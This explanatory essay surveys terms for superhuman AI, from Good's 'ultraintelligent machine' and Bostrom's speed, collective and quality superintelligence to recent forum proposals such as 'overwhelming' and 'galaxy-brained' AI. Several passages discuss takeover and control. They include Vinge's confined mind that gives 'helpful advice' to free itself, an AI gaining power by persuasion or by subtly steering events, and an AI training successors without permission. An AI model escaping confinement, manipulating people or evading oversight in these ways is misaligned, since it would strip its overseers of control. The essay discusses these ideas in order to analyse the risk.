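# Terms for separating moderately superhuman AI from godlike superintelligence

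## What different things are called superintelligence?

Superintelligence is intelligence above the human level. The word can apply to any mind, but today it nearly always refers to artificial intelligence (AI). Writers on AI disagree about how far above the human level a system has to be, and at which tasks, so the word covers systems that have little in common.

"Superintelligence" could refer to any of three kinds of AI. The first outperforms every human in a single domain, like Stockfish, which only plays chess. The second would be slightly better than the best human experts at virtually all mental work, from physics to drafting contracts. The third would outthink all of humanity working together. Only the first kind has been built. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts chess programs among the "superintelligent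 narrow AIs" that already exist. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), excludes any system that excels in only one domain and reserves the word for AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything.

### Narrow, general and superhuman

Narrow AI is skilled at one task or a few similar ones. General AI can do many different kinds of tasks, so the same model can answer a letter, fix a computer program and explain a theorem. The difference is one of degree, and no agreed number of tasks makes a system general.

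Superhuman means better than every human at a given task, by any margin. A system can be superhuman at one task without being superhuman at others, as a pocket calculator is at arithmetic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI smarter than people would probably kill everyone, use the word this way in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that chess programs are superhuman at chess, and that it is natural to ask what happens once AIs are superhuman at scientific discovery or strategic planning, and then at everything. They use "intelligence" to describe what a machine can do, regardless of what goes on inside it. The definitions of superintelligence below do the same, so a machine could qualify without being conscious or reasoning as people do.

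Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines it mainly by range, as skill across at least the variety of intellectual tasks that a person can perform. According to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, some people already apply the term to DeepMind's Gato because that one model handles many tasks, but the term more commonly requires at least human-level competence as well. Authors differ on which human sets that level, and Genewein and colleagues use the median person on most cognitive tasks. "Human-level" is slightly misleading, since AISafety.info expects AI to be vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it reaches human level at all of them. Researchers call this unevenness a jagged profile.

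Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is general AI above human level, and its definitions vary even more. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, defines it as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts. They also concede that an AI that only equalled human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, between AGI and ASI as they define them. They do not name this level because their argument does not need a finer scale.

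### Breadth, margin and comparison group

Each of these definitions sets three things, explicitly or by default: the domains in which the AI must surpass humans (breadth), how far it must surpass them (margin), and which humans it is compared with (comparison group). The comparison group might be the median person, the best expert, a large organisation or all of humanity. Genewein and colleagues raise nearly the same questions (which tasks, which types of intelligence, which humans) before settling for a rough characterisation.

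The table places the three systems on these axes and gives each a name.

| System | Breadth | Margin | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program: *narrowly superhuman AI* | One game | Very large | The best human player |
| General AI slightly ahead of the best expert in every field: *moderately superhuman AI* | Virtually all cognitive domains | Small | The best individual in each field |
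| AI that could outthink all of humanity: *vastly superhuman AI* | Virtually all cognitive domains | So large that nobody could close it by adding people | Humanity as a whole |

The chess program and the vastly superhuman AI look like opposites, and in breadth they are. On the other two questions they sit close together. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, a system that converts the difference between two ratings into an expected share of the points. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts the program at about 3700 and the highest rating any human has reached at 2882. A gap of that size means the program should take roughly a hundred points for every one that Magnus Carlsen took at his peak. (Programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, so the figure is rough.)

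Comparing an AI with a larger group of humans would probably not help the humans much. The Effective Altruism Forum essay describes a hypothetical match in which all the world's grandmasters confer over one move a day against DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero. Its author would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win a hundred games before the grandmasters won one. Nobody has tested this, but if the author is right, a narrow AI can already outclass all of humanity in its domain, and only its narrowness keeps it out of the table's last row.

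The two general systems have the same breadth but differ in margin and comparison group, which are harder to separate than the table suggests. An AI slightly better than the best person in each field would have a small lead over a panel of those people but a large lead over any one of them, because nobody is best at everything. It would be only slightly better than the best physicist at physics, for example, but far better than that physicist at contract law. It might have no lead over a laboratory with thousands of staff. However, Genewein and colleagues point out that a single ASI might consist of millions of instances working in parallel. They set their bar at large groups of people partly to avoid having to say where one AI ends and a collective of AIs begins.

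Even within a single domain, a system can be superhuman at some tasks and not at others. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* describes a position where White has extra pieces that cannot break through Black's defences. A person sees that the game is a draw. Stockfish, which relies on deep search, rates White as clearly winning until the search comes near the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves each without a capture or a pawn move. One reader replied that the developers could probably fix this, but that the fix has not added enough playing strength to justify the extra complexity. Stockfish is therefore superhuman at winning games but not at judging every position, and whether it is "superhuman at chess" depends on which is meant.

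### Bostrom's definition

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies the term to any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition addresses all three questions but doesn't fully answer any of them.

"Virtually all domains of interest" allows exceptions without indicating how many, and it does not specify whose interest counts. "Greatly exceeds" comes with no number or test. "Humans" could mean typical people, the most gifted people, or everybody at once. The moderately superhuman AI in the table greatly exceeds a typical person in virtually every domain but only slightly exceeds the best expert in each field, so it is a superintelligence if the comparison is with typical people but not if it is with the best experts. AISafety.info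 calls Bostrom's definition by far the highest bar among the terms it lists. That is true if "humans" means the most gifted people or everybody at once, but if it means typical people, the bar is well below the one that Genewein and colleagues set.

In a critical lecture on warnings about AI, Wilks (2019) quotes another of Bostrom's definitions, which describes intellects that far outperform "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains", and notes that Bostrom concedes its vagueness. This version narrows the comparison group to the best minds, but still does not settle whether the AI is compared with them one at a time or together. It also relaxes the breadth from "virtually all" domains to "many". Wilks observes that the definition needs some such word, because without one it would include computers that have long outperformed people in narrow domains from arithmetic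 to chess.

According to the notes of an online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, later pages of Bostrom's 2014 book would clear up the vagueness of the term. They do so in part, by distinguishing superintelligence by speed, collective size and quality. But the passages that AI Impacts quotes describe the machine only as "much faster" or "vastly qualitatively smarter", without specifying by how much.

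A stricter definition can be too strict because some domains have a ceiling. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe produces a draw, and a careful child can manage it, so no machine will ever greatly exceed humans there. Bostrom's definition allows for such exceptions with the word "virtually". Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, an encyclopedia entry last revised in 2016, requires that in every cognitive domain a superintelligence either beat all humans by a significant margin or play so well that improvement is impossible. *The Problem* requires a substantial lead in "all capacities" and makes no exception for domains with a ceiling. Taken literally, its definition would exclude every AI because of games like tic-tac-toe, which is presumably unintended.

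### Why the ambiguity matters more now

This loose usage caused little confusion while every general AI was hypothetical. Yudkowsky's entry says that people who discuss a superintelligence usually suppose either that an intelligence explosion has happened, in which an AI improves its own design and quickly surpasses humans, or that a long period of progress has brought AI close to its limits. Both scenarios assume a system far beyond humans, so readers did not need to ask whether it was slightly or vastly better than the best expert.

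Existing systems no longer fit that picture. Genewein and colleagues judge that the models of 2026 are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI, and they cite one that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. Such a model is far broader than a chess program but narrower than the other two systems in the table. Someone can now correctly describe a product as superhuman at certain tasks, and a listener may think they mean a machine that could overpower humanity.

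The same confusion arises in forecasts. At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, or the next at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031 (NDTV, 2026). The Forum's live blog gives 2030 for the collective milestone (World Economic Forum, 2026). Musk distinguished the two milestones and dated them about four years apart, but a headline about "superintelligence" could refer to either. The word "smarter" also doesn't specify at what, or by how much.

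The distinction also matters for research. Yudkowsky expects most problems of AI alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, to appear before full superintelligence does. He therefore advises writers to name the specific ability that causes a problem, since the problem rarely requires a superintelligence, even though one would usually be enough to cause it.

### What "godlike" means

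"Godlike" is an informal word for vastly superhuman AI, at the far end of the scale. It has no agreed threshold, and it suggests unlimited power, which the technical literature does not claim. Genewein and colleagues write that an ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physics and the theory of computation limit every possible machine. For instance, there is a limit to how much any system can learn from a given amount of data. They also do not assume that an ASI could cure ageing or upload human brains.

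The Effective Altruism Forum essay calls AlphaZero "godlike" at chess but also describes its limits. AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, and it mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. The essay estimates its rating at 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points, so playing without a queen, worth nine or ten pawns, would lower its effective strength to about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then win easily. This is arithmetic on ratings, with no match to back it up, but it is reasonable to think that a large enough disadvantage in resources can outweigh a large advantage in skill. An AI acting on the world would still need energy, and equipment to extract and carry it.

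How far the chess analogy applies is debatable. A commenter on *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggested ordering tic-tac-toe, chess and go by how many strategies each allows, and then extrapolating. A person can draw against a perfect machine at tic-tac-toe. At chess the machine wins with moves that experts can mostly follow, and go, according to the commenters, looks different again. The real world allows far more strategies than any board game. Yudkowsky's entry makes a similar point with the example of a superintelligence determined to win a real game of tic-tac-toe, which might ignore the board and sabotage the opponent.

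Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence would have limits but denies that this is much comfort. A supernova is not infinitely hot, he writes, but a flame-retardant suit would still not protect anyone from one. In his other example, a superintelligence could not state the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no human should be able to predict that its estimate will be ten per cent too low, because it would already have accounted for any reason the human had for thinking so.

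## How did earlier writers separate weak from strong superintelligence?

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good used a single term for machines above the human level. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine must far outperform even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, but Good did not quantify "far".

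Good's definition covers machines far beyond the cleverest person but leaves out those only slightly better. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones in turn. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. But a machine only slightly better than people, and only at designing machines, might be enough to start the process. Good's definition is therefore stricter than his argument requires, and later writers found it useful to name a lower starting point.

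Good also distinguished speed from other mental strengths. He wrote that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and people in imagination. A machine that was merely faster would not meet his definition.

Some press accounts credit the mathematician John von Neumann with first using the word "superintelligence", while others credit John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes a 1958 recollection by Stanislaw Ulam in which von Neumann used a different term, describing accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still meant ordinary technical progress, not the creation of superhuman minds.

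### Vinge's faster mind and better mind

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, divided superhuman minds into two sorts while arguing about whether people could confine one. Eric Drexler, known for his books on nanotechnology, had suggested that rules or physical confinement would let people use such a mind safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to their house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Vinge argued that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

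The prisoner in this example thinks faster than the masters but is no cleverer. Vinge called this weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would take more than speeding up a human-level mind, though he found it hard to say what more. As a comparison, he asked whether a sped-up dog's mind would produce any human insight even after a thousand years of experience. He plainly expected the answer to be no, but added that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

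Later in the essay, Vinge suggested what a strongly superhuman mind might be like. It could communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, merge parts of itself with parts of another mind, and grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on. He believed that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak sort, and that people would make better guesses about the future by thinking about the strong sort.

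Vinge's two terms do not correspond to moderately and vastly superhuman AI. "Weak" is a misleading word for the faster mind, because its lead over humans could be enormous. At a million times human speed, it would do more than 2,700 years of thinking in a day. Vinge's own example of a weakly superhuman mind is a prisoner whom nobody can keep confined. A strongly superhuman mind, meanwhile, could be only a little ahead of any person in what it produced.

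### Bostrom's early definitions

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that excelled only at formal or technical work would not qualify. Companies and the scientific community did not qualify either, because Bostrom did not regard them as intellects and because one brain does better than they do in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

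The same paper describes weak superintelligence as an intellect with about the same abilities as a human brain but much greater speed, though it does not specify how much greater. Bostrom thought that it could follow human-level AI without new ideas about software. If processors doubled in speed every eighteen months, an AI moved to new hardware would think about a thousand times as fast after fifteen years.

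Bostrom described the strong kind more fully in the Transhumanist FAQ, a guide to the movement that favours using technology to extend human abilities. He posted a draft of the entry to a mailing list in August 1998, and Bostrom (2003) makes the same division. Its example of weak superintelligence is an upload, a copy of a person's brain running on a computer. At a thousand times the speed of the original, an upload would think a thousand times as many thoughts in a given period and perceive the world as slowed by the same factor. A strong superintelligence would also be "smarter in a qualitative sense". Bostrom suggested that larger or better-connected networks of neurons might supply some of the missing abilities, while others might require a wholesale reorganisation of the mind. He too used the example of a speeded-up dog.

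Weak superintelligence fits awkwardly under either of Bostrom's general definitions. A sped-up upload of an average person would have no more wisdom or social skill than that person. It would be "much smarter than the best human brains" only if thinking the same thoughts sooner counts as being smarter. It fits slightly better under the FAQ's wording, which requires the capacity to "radically outperform" the best brains, because a very fast mind would outperform people at tasks where the amount of work done in a year matters most. But it might never have an idea that a better physicist would have had. Bostrom presented weak and strong superintelligence as a distinction people sometimes make, and warned that it might not be clear-cut.

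### Chalmers's AI, AI+ and AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers defined three levels of AI by intelligence, leaving out speed. In *The Singularity* (2010), "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers assumed that speed and intelligence are independent, so speeding up a system does not by itself make it more intelligent. An upload of an ordinary person would therefore still be AI rather than AI+, even at a million times human speed.

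Of the older schemes, Chalmers's comes closest to separating moderately from vastly superhuman AI, because its levels differ in how far they exceed human intelligence. The match is not exact, because AI+ has no upper limit and so includes every AI++. Chalmers also has no name for a system that is above the best human but well short of AI++. He compares AI with a single person, whereas vastly superhuman AI must outmatch humanity as a whole. That difference is smaller than it looks, because AI++ is at least as far above the best human as the best human is above a mouse, and adding more mice would not close that gap.

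Chalmers used the levels to split Good's argument into steps that a critic could accept or reject separately. The steps are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a war or a deliberate halt. To get from AI to AI+, developers would need to have built the AI by a method they could keep improving. Chalmers thought this likely, since people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm.

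The intelligence explosion occurs between AI+ and AI++. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is the assumption that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this holds and the first AI+ is more intelligent than its designer, it can design a successor that improves on it by at least the same ratio, and the successor can do likewise. If AI++ means some fixed multiple of human intelligence, the series must eventually reach it. With Chalmers's illustrative multiple of 100 and gains of ten per cent per generation, this would take 49 generations starting from the human level.

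Chalmers considered the proportionality thesis the most promising target for critics. Returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent in one generation allowed only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5. If the gains kept halving, the series would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point, and the world would have AI+ but never AI++. Somebody can therefore believe that AI will surpass the most intelligent human but never exceed humans as far as humans exceed mice, a position that is hard to express with Good's single term.

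Both levels depend on intelligence being something people can compare across very different systems. Chalmers offered a version of the argument that instead needs one ability that amplifies itself, perhaps programming skill, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. Scientific skill might well rise with programming skill, but he was less sure about wisdom. He also doubted that abilities that are correlated in humans must be correlated in machines. An explosion could therefore take a system to the level of AI++ in some abilities but not in others.

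### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book keeps the distinction between a mind that is faster than a human's and one that is better in quality, and adds a third form, collective superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, summarises all three.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it, though it might partly overcome this by having a tiny body or living in a virtual environment.

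A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best at tasks that divide into parts, and it can be improved by adding members or organising them better. Companies and scientific fields already combine intellects in this way, so Bostrom reserved the term for collectives that far outperform any that exist. One participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion objected that this threshold rises as human organisations improve.

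A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. Its advantage over humans would resemble that of humans over other animals, or of people who have a certain mental ability over people who lack it. In *Quality superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia, Pablo and Leo add a condition from the book that the system must be at least as fast as a human mind. Without this condition, the term might cover a machine that had profound thoughts once a century.

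The notes in *Superintelligence 5* compare the forms of superintelligence to ways of being a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. More people can't always replace a faster one. A person working ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Members of a group also have to spend time communicating, but they may bring different knowledge and approaches, although a single fast mind could in principle try several approaches in turn.

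Science offers some evidence about how well collectives scale, but it is hard to interpret. A participant in the same discussion estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and concluded that the scientific community cannot absorb most of what its members produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had solved the easier problems. The estimate should be treated with caution because it came from the participant's own unpublished counts. But if the fall was anywhere near that large, adding more minds is a poor way to get more discoveries under either explanation.

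Bostrom distinguishes between the direct and indirect reach of his three forms of superintelligence. Direct reach is what a system can do as it stands, and it differs among the three forms. Indirect reach also includes whatever the system could do after building something better. Bostrom holds that the three forms have equal indirect reach because each could eventually create the others. He had already described one such route in a 2005 postscript to his earlier paper. An upload on a fast computer would be weakly superintelligent, he wrote, and it might then be possible to enhance its architecture to create strong superintelligence. Chalmers suggested something similar about copied brains. Copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent, but copies running on fast hardware or in large clusters might develop AI+ much sooner than people could.

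Speed, collective and quality superintelligence have equal indirect reach because each could eventually build the others, but that could take a day or a century, so they are not necessarily equally dangerous or useful at a given moment. They are sources of advantage rather than ranked levels, and a system could draw on all three at once. Each term also assumes a large advantage, so an AI that was only slightly faster, better organised and more insightful than the best experts might be moderately superhuman without belonging to any of the three. A common scale would be hard to construct, too. Ten times the speed has a clear meaning, but *Superintelligence 5* points out that it is not obvious what multiplying the quality of a mind by ten would involve.

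### Would enough time make a fast mind equal to a better one?

Vinge used the example of a sped-up dog to argue that speed alone would not produce strong superintelligence. He also argued, when discussing immortality, that a mind which stays at the same capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years. A mind running at a million times human speed would reach that age in a day or two, so if he was right, extra time would soon stop being useful to it.

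The opposing view is that humans have crossed a threshold of generality that dogs have not, and that minds beyond it differ only in speed and memory. A person can follow written instructions, which a dog cannot do however long it lives. In September 1998 Doug Bailey asked on a mailing list whether a superintelligence could achieve anything that billions of humans could not, given enough time and resources. Bostrom replied that a strong superintelligence would no doubt be computable, meaning that some step-by-step procedure would reproduce everything it did. Humans could then carry out the steps themselves. The 2003 FAQ makes the same point about a single person, who could compute anything a computer can if they lived long enough, made no mistakes and had enough scrap paper.

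The argument is sound within its limits, but the times involved are absurdly long. Bostrom estimated that human-level intelligence requires between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. Even at the lower figure, a person working by hand at one operation a second would need about three million years to reproduce one second of a human-level machine's computation. A mind running a million times faster than that person would still need about three years. A strong superintelligence would presumably take longer to simulate than a human-level machine.

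Someone who has a superintelligence's program can work through it without understanding it, as a clerk can fill in a tax form without understanding the tax, but that does not show that they could have written the program. If unlimited time is allowed, the argument also makes ordinary people equal to a strong superintelligence, even without speeding them up. It therefore erases the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence only by also erasing the one between human and superhuman intelligence. Any useful comparison of minds has to include a time limit.

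Bostrom wrote that humans could in principle do everything a superintelligence could, but that the difference in processing power might be so great that calling the superintelligence qualitatively superior would be the least misleading description. He added that its speed would also help it find better concepts and rules of thumb, so the difference in speed would soon look like a difference in quality.

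Bailey had also asked whether a Roman philosopher, given a test based on Bostrom's definition, would take modern people for superintelligences. Bostrom answered with psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence, which depends on knowledge and conceptual tools, and fluid intelligence, which is closer to raw processing power. Modern people have better tools than the Romans but about the same raw ability, so a gifted Roman child brought up today could do what anyone else does. But no amount of education would bring a modern person to the level of a superintelligence. He added that the two forms of intelligence are not sharply distinct.

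A better argument for the power of speed is that a fast mind could try to become a superior mind instead of simulating one. Vinge's remark about rewiring the dog allows for this. People, unlike dogs, can study their own brains, so a human-like mind with thousands of years to spend on the problem might find improvements that its makers had missed. How soon it found them would depend on how much of the work was thinking. One participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion pointed out that a superintelligent drug developer would still have to wait years to see a drug's effects on patients, and that a faster observer would not see a once-a-decade astronomical event any sooner. Improving software involves less waiting of this kind, so a fast mind that ran as a program would probably find it easier to redesign itself than to cure a disease.

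## Which names have recently been proposed for AI far beyond humanity?

"Overwhelming superintelligence" is a recent name for AI far more capable than humanity as a whole. Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong and posts there as Raemon, proposed it in a short post. The post is probably from late 2025, because it mentions *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September, and in a reply to commenters Arnold describes a search he had just run with GPT-5, OpenAI's main model that autumn.

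Raemon was responding to arguments over what counts as superintelligence. People who had always used the word for a mind overwhelmingly smarter than humanity felt that others were diluting it by applying it to models that were very good at some coding tasks but poor at generalising or staying focused. He did not think they could preserve that meaning. Most of the AIs people want to talk about, he wrote, are somewhat general, somewhat superintelligent and somewhat aligned, so people will keep stretching the simple words to fit them. He advised anyone who wants to protect a specific concept to give it "a clunky name that people don't want to use in casual conversation".

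His own concept was AI that is "overwhelmingly superhuman compared to humanity". He feared it partly because it could outthink humanity strategically and would take any small mismatch between its goals and human ones to an extreme. He believed that if anyone builds such an AI without hitting a fairly narrow alignment target, everyone probably dies. These fears are not part of the definition, so an overwhelming superintelligence could in principle be well aligned.

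The concept of AI far beyond humanity is older than the recent names for it. Bostrom's 2014 book uses "strong superintelligence" for "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". Bostrom had earlier used the same phrase for a qualitatively better mind, so anyone who uses it now has to explain which meaning they intend. Nate Soares has written of "hard" superintelligence, and at least one reader asked him what that meant.

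### Careful moderate superintelligence

Raemon contrasted overwhelming superintelligence with "careful moderate superintelligence", meaning systems more capable than any individual human but not more capable than humanity as a whole. People would run many copies under careful control, and no single copy would be a threat. The term describes moderately superhuman AI with an added assumption about how people use it. Raemon thought it entirely possible to build such systems without everyone dying.

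He still worried about such systems because they might eventually give rise to an overwhelming one, and because sharing a planet with slightly smarter modern humans has gone badly for chimpanzees and Neanderthals. The AIs could gain more power without attacking anyone, by subtly steering events while remaining very useful.

The Neanderthal example is weak evidence about intelligence. A commenter objected that modern humans had various advantages over Neanderthals, rather than simply outclassing them in intelligence. Raemon did not insist on the example. His GPT-5 search had suggested that individual Neanderthals may have been about as smart as modern humans, who seem to have been better at acquiring and sharing innovations. A chatbot's summary does not settle the question, but if it is right, a species can lose out to another whose members are individually no smarter.

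That possibility makes "moderate" harder to apply. Another commenter pointed out that an "instance" of an AI has no clear boundary. It could be a single line of reasoning, everything one company runs, or every copy with the same source code or goals. The better the copies can coordinate, the more sense it makes to assess them together, as Genewein and colleagues do when they treat millions of instances as one ASI. A million moderately superhuman copies might therefore be a moderate or an overwhelming superintelligence, depending on how an observer counts them.

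### Rival names

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which studies how people could safely use AI systems they do not trust. He already used the term "galaxy-brained superintelligence" for something similar, though he called the term dumb. It refers to an AI so qualitatively intelligent that people could not be confident about what it could or could not accomplish, even if it had few resources and many constraints.

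People can be sure of beating a chess program if its handicap is large enough, but no handicap would make them sure of beating a galaxy-brained AI. One drawback is that the definition depends on the observer as well as the machine. If scientists came to understand an AI better, it might stop being galaxy-brained without becoming less intelligent.

A user called One suggested "hyperintelligence". Another commenter saw no reason to avoid catchy words like this, though they accepted that a more descriptive term would have advantages. "Hyperintelligence" sounds like a level above superintelligence, but the word alone does not indicate where that level begins.

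Another commenter chose "takeover-capable AI", which names what people fear without implying that an AI would need a different category of intelligence to take over. The commenter argued that individual humans have repeatedly gained control of large parts of the world while being smarter than the people around them in only limited ways. An AI might do the same through ordinary social dominance, by persuading one person after another that they would be better off listening to it.

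According to *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, the AI's decision whether to try is much more complicated, presumably because an attempt could fail and leave it worse off. The term "takeover-capable" covers an AI that would almost certainly succeed, but it could also cover one with a single risky plan.

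Another suggestion was "independence gaining" AGI, meaning an AI that could obtain energy, hardware and anything else it needed without further human help. The comment proposing it was probably by jrincayc, a LessWrong user who uses the phrase elsewhere. In the comment's examples, an AI connected to today's internet might earn money from intellectual work and order circuit boards by post. One with only the technology of the 1800s might mine coal and build a steam engine to power a mechanical computer, then gradually build faster machines.

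The intelligence needed for independence therefore depends on the equipment available, so a computer that already controlled a factory would need much less than one that had to start with nothing. In another comment, jrincayc was "fairly certain" that an accident with such an AI was possible by 2010, and thought it might have been possible by about 1985. He or she does not give the full argument for this there, and few people would agree with it, but the comment shows how low someone can set a danger threshold when the definition does not mention human intelligence.

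Someone else preferred "out-of-control superintelligence" because it sounds suitably alarming. The person who proposed "independence gaining" replied that a neutral name was better because people could then speak of an aligned independence gaining AGI without contradicting themselves. They also doubted that an AI must be superintelligent to gain independence.

### Five thresholds

One commenter listed five meanings that a good vocabulary ought to keep apart:

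1. Smarter than the median human.
2. Smarter than the smartest human.
3. Smarter than all of humanity put together.
4. Smart enough to have a 50 per cent chance of killing all humans if it chose to, given the current level of countermeasures.
5. Smart enough to have the same chance even against the best possible countermeasures.

For the first three, the commenter counted only abilities relevant to AI risk, so a system that couldn't write good poetry could still qualify. The commenter thought it clear that no AI at the time met any of the five descriptions.

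An AI would not have to reach these levels in order. The first three are defined by comparing abilities, and the last two by estimating who would win a conflict. An AI that was extremely good at designing pathogens but worse than the median person at persuasion might reach level 4 without reaching level 1. Level 3 is also based on humanity's full ability, which people might not use. Another commenter noted that if people used only a fraction of their power against an AI, it might win without matching humanity's full strength.

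Level 4 is close to "takeover-capable AI" but specifies a probability of 50 per cent. This makes the threshold more definite, though no easier to measure, because nobody can run the conflict a hundred times and count the results. Level 5 is more like "galaxy-brained". It assumes the best possible defences, so improving the world's actual defences would not change which AIs qualify. Whether an AI qualifies depends only on its own abilities and on what the best possible defences would be, which is difficult to judge.

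### Intelligence and defences

Shlegeris's main objection to "overwhelming superintelligence" was that the term conflates how intelligent an AI is with how well humanity has prepared, since both affect whether the AI overwhelms humanity. The same AI might overwhelm a world where companies have poor computer security and laboratories make any DNA sequence a customer orders, but fail in a world where companies watch their AI systems closely and laboratories screen every order.

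For this reason, Shlegeris thought it odd to use "overwhelmingly" to modify "superintelligent". He suggested "overwhelming, superintelligent AI" for a system with both properties, but added that people do not usually want to discuss only such systems. He thought anyone who means AI that poses a substantial risk of takeover should probably leave out the word "superintelligence", since an AI might pose that risk without being superintelligent.

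Raemon replied that the mixture was more an advantage than a flaw. He argued that people want to avoid being overwhelmed by an unfriendly AI, and that they can do this either by not building AI above a certain level of power or by making civilisation more robust. He agreed that the term was fuzzy but thought reality was fuzzy too.

This is a good defence of the term as a description of what people fear, but a weaker one when somebody has to choose a remedy, which was Shlegeris's point. He thinks that trying to control AI is basically hopeless above some level of capability, and he wants a name for that level. If better security could prevent a takeover, a government should spend money on it. If the AI were galaxy-brained, the same spending might achieve nothing, and the only reliable precaution would be not to build it. A government cannot tell which case it faces from a word that covers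 both.

Raemon later conceded that he had originally used "overwhelmingly" in roughly the way that Shlegeris used "galaxy-brained". Under his new definition, an overwhelmingly superintelligent AI is so smart that humanity would have to change by a similar number of orders of magnitude to stand up to it. He thought this would probably require people to enhance their own intelligence, or to use powerful but not overwhelmingly superintelligent AI to oversee the whole planet's security.

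Under the new definition, ordinary improvements in defence would no longer stop an AI from qualifying, which resolves much of the objection. The term also becomes close in meaning to "vastly superhuman AI". Raemon still had reservations about "galaxy-brained", because he thought it blurred the difference between a very powerful mind in a data centre on Earth and an AI with a galaxy's resources.

### AI that could soon build something stronger

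Raemon's post mentioned in a parenthesis that he was also worried about AIs that might quickly make themselves overwhelming. Shlegeris thought this concern deserved more discussion. He argued that an AI already beyond human control and an AI that could build one require different precautions, so people should not treat them as a single danger.

The distinction resembles Bostrom's between direct and indirect reach, or what a system can do now and what it could do after building something better. A company running a moderately superhuman AI in its data centre might still be able to check the AI's work, limit its computing power and stop it from training a successor without permission. The main task is then to prevent the AI from creating a galaxy-brained one in ways that people have not approved. If the AI is already galaxy-brained, it is too late for that, and nobody could count on the other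 precautions either.

How much the distinction helps depends on how quickly one kind of AI could produce the other. Shlegeris thought it very likely that superintelligent AIs could build galaxy-brained ones within months to years if they received or stole the necessary resources, but he did not think it obvious that they could with extremely limited resources. A commenter asked what would keep the resources limited, since AI control researchers had always been careful to say that their methods were for AI near the human level. Another participant took Shlegeris to mean such near-human systems, which might be able to develop a successor but would not get the chance if people controlled them well enough.

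*The Problem* suggests a shorter interval, since it expects human-level generality to lead quickly to ASI. If the interval were a few days, separate names would be of little use, because nobody would have time to act on the difference. A year or two could give people time to notice what an AI could do and restrict it. Raemon accepted the distinction and found the second kind of AI somewhat less worrying, though he would prefer that nobody built either until researchers were much more confident about alignment.

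### Superhuman and superintelligent AI

Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book prompted Raemon's post, define two terms of their own in *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on the book's website. One is "superhuman AI", which has whatever "spark of generality" separates humans from chimpanzees and is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true. Its lead might be small, and the best humans might still beat it at a few tasks. The term therefore covers moderately superhuman AI and everything above it. It does not cover chess programs, although the two call those programs superhuman at chess.

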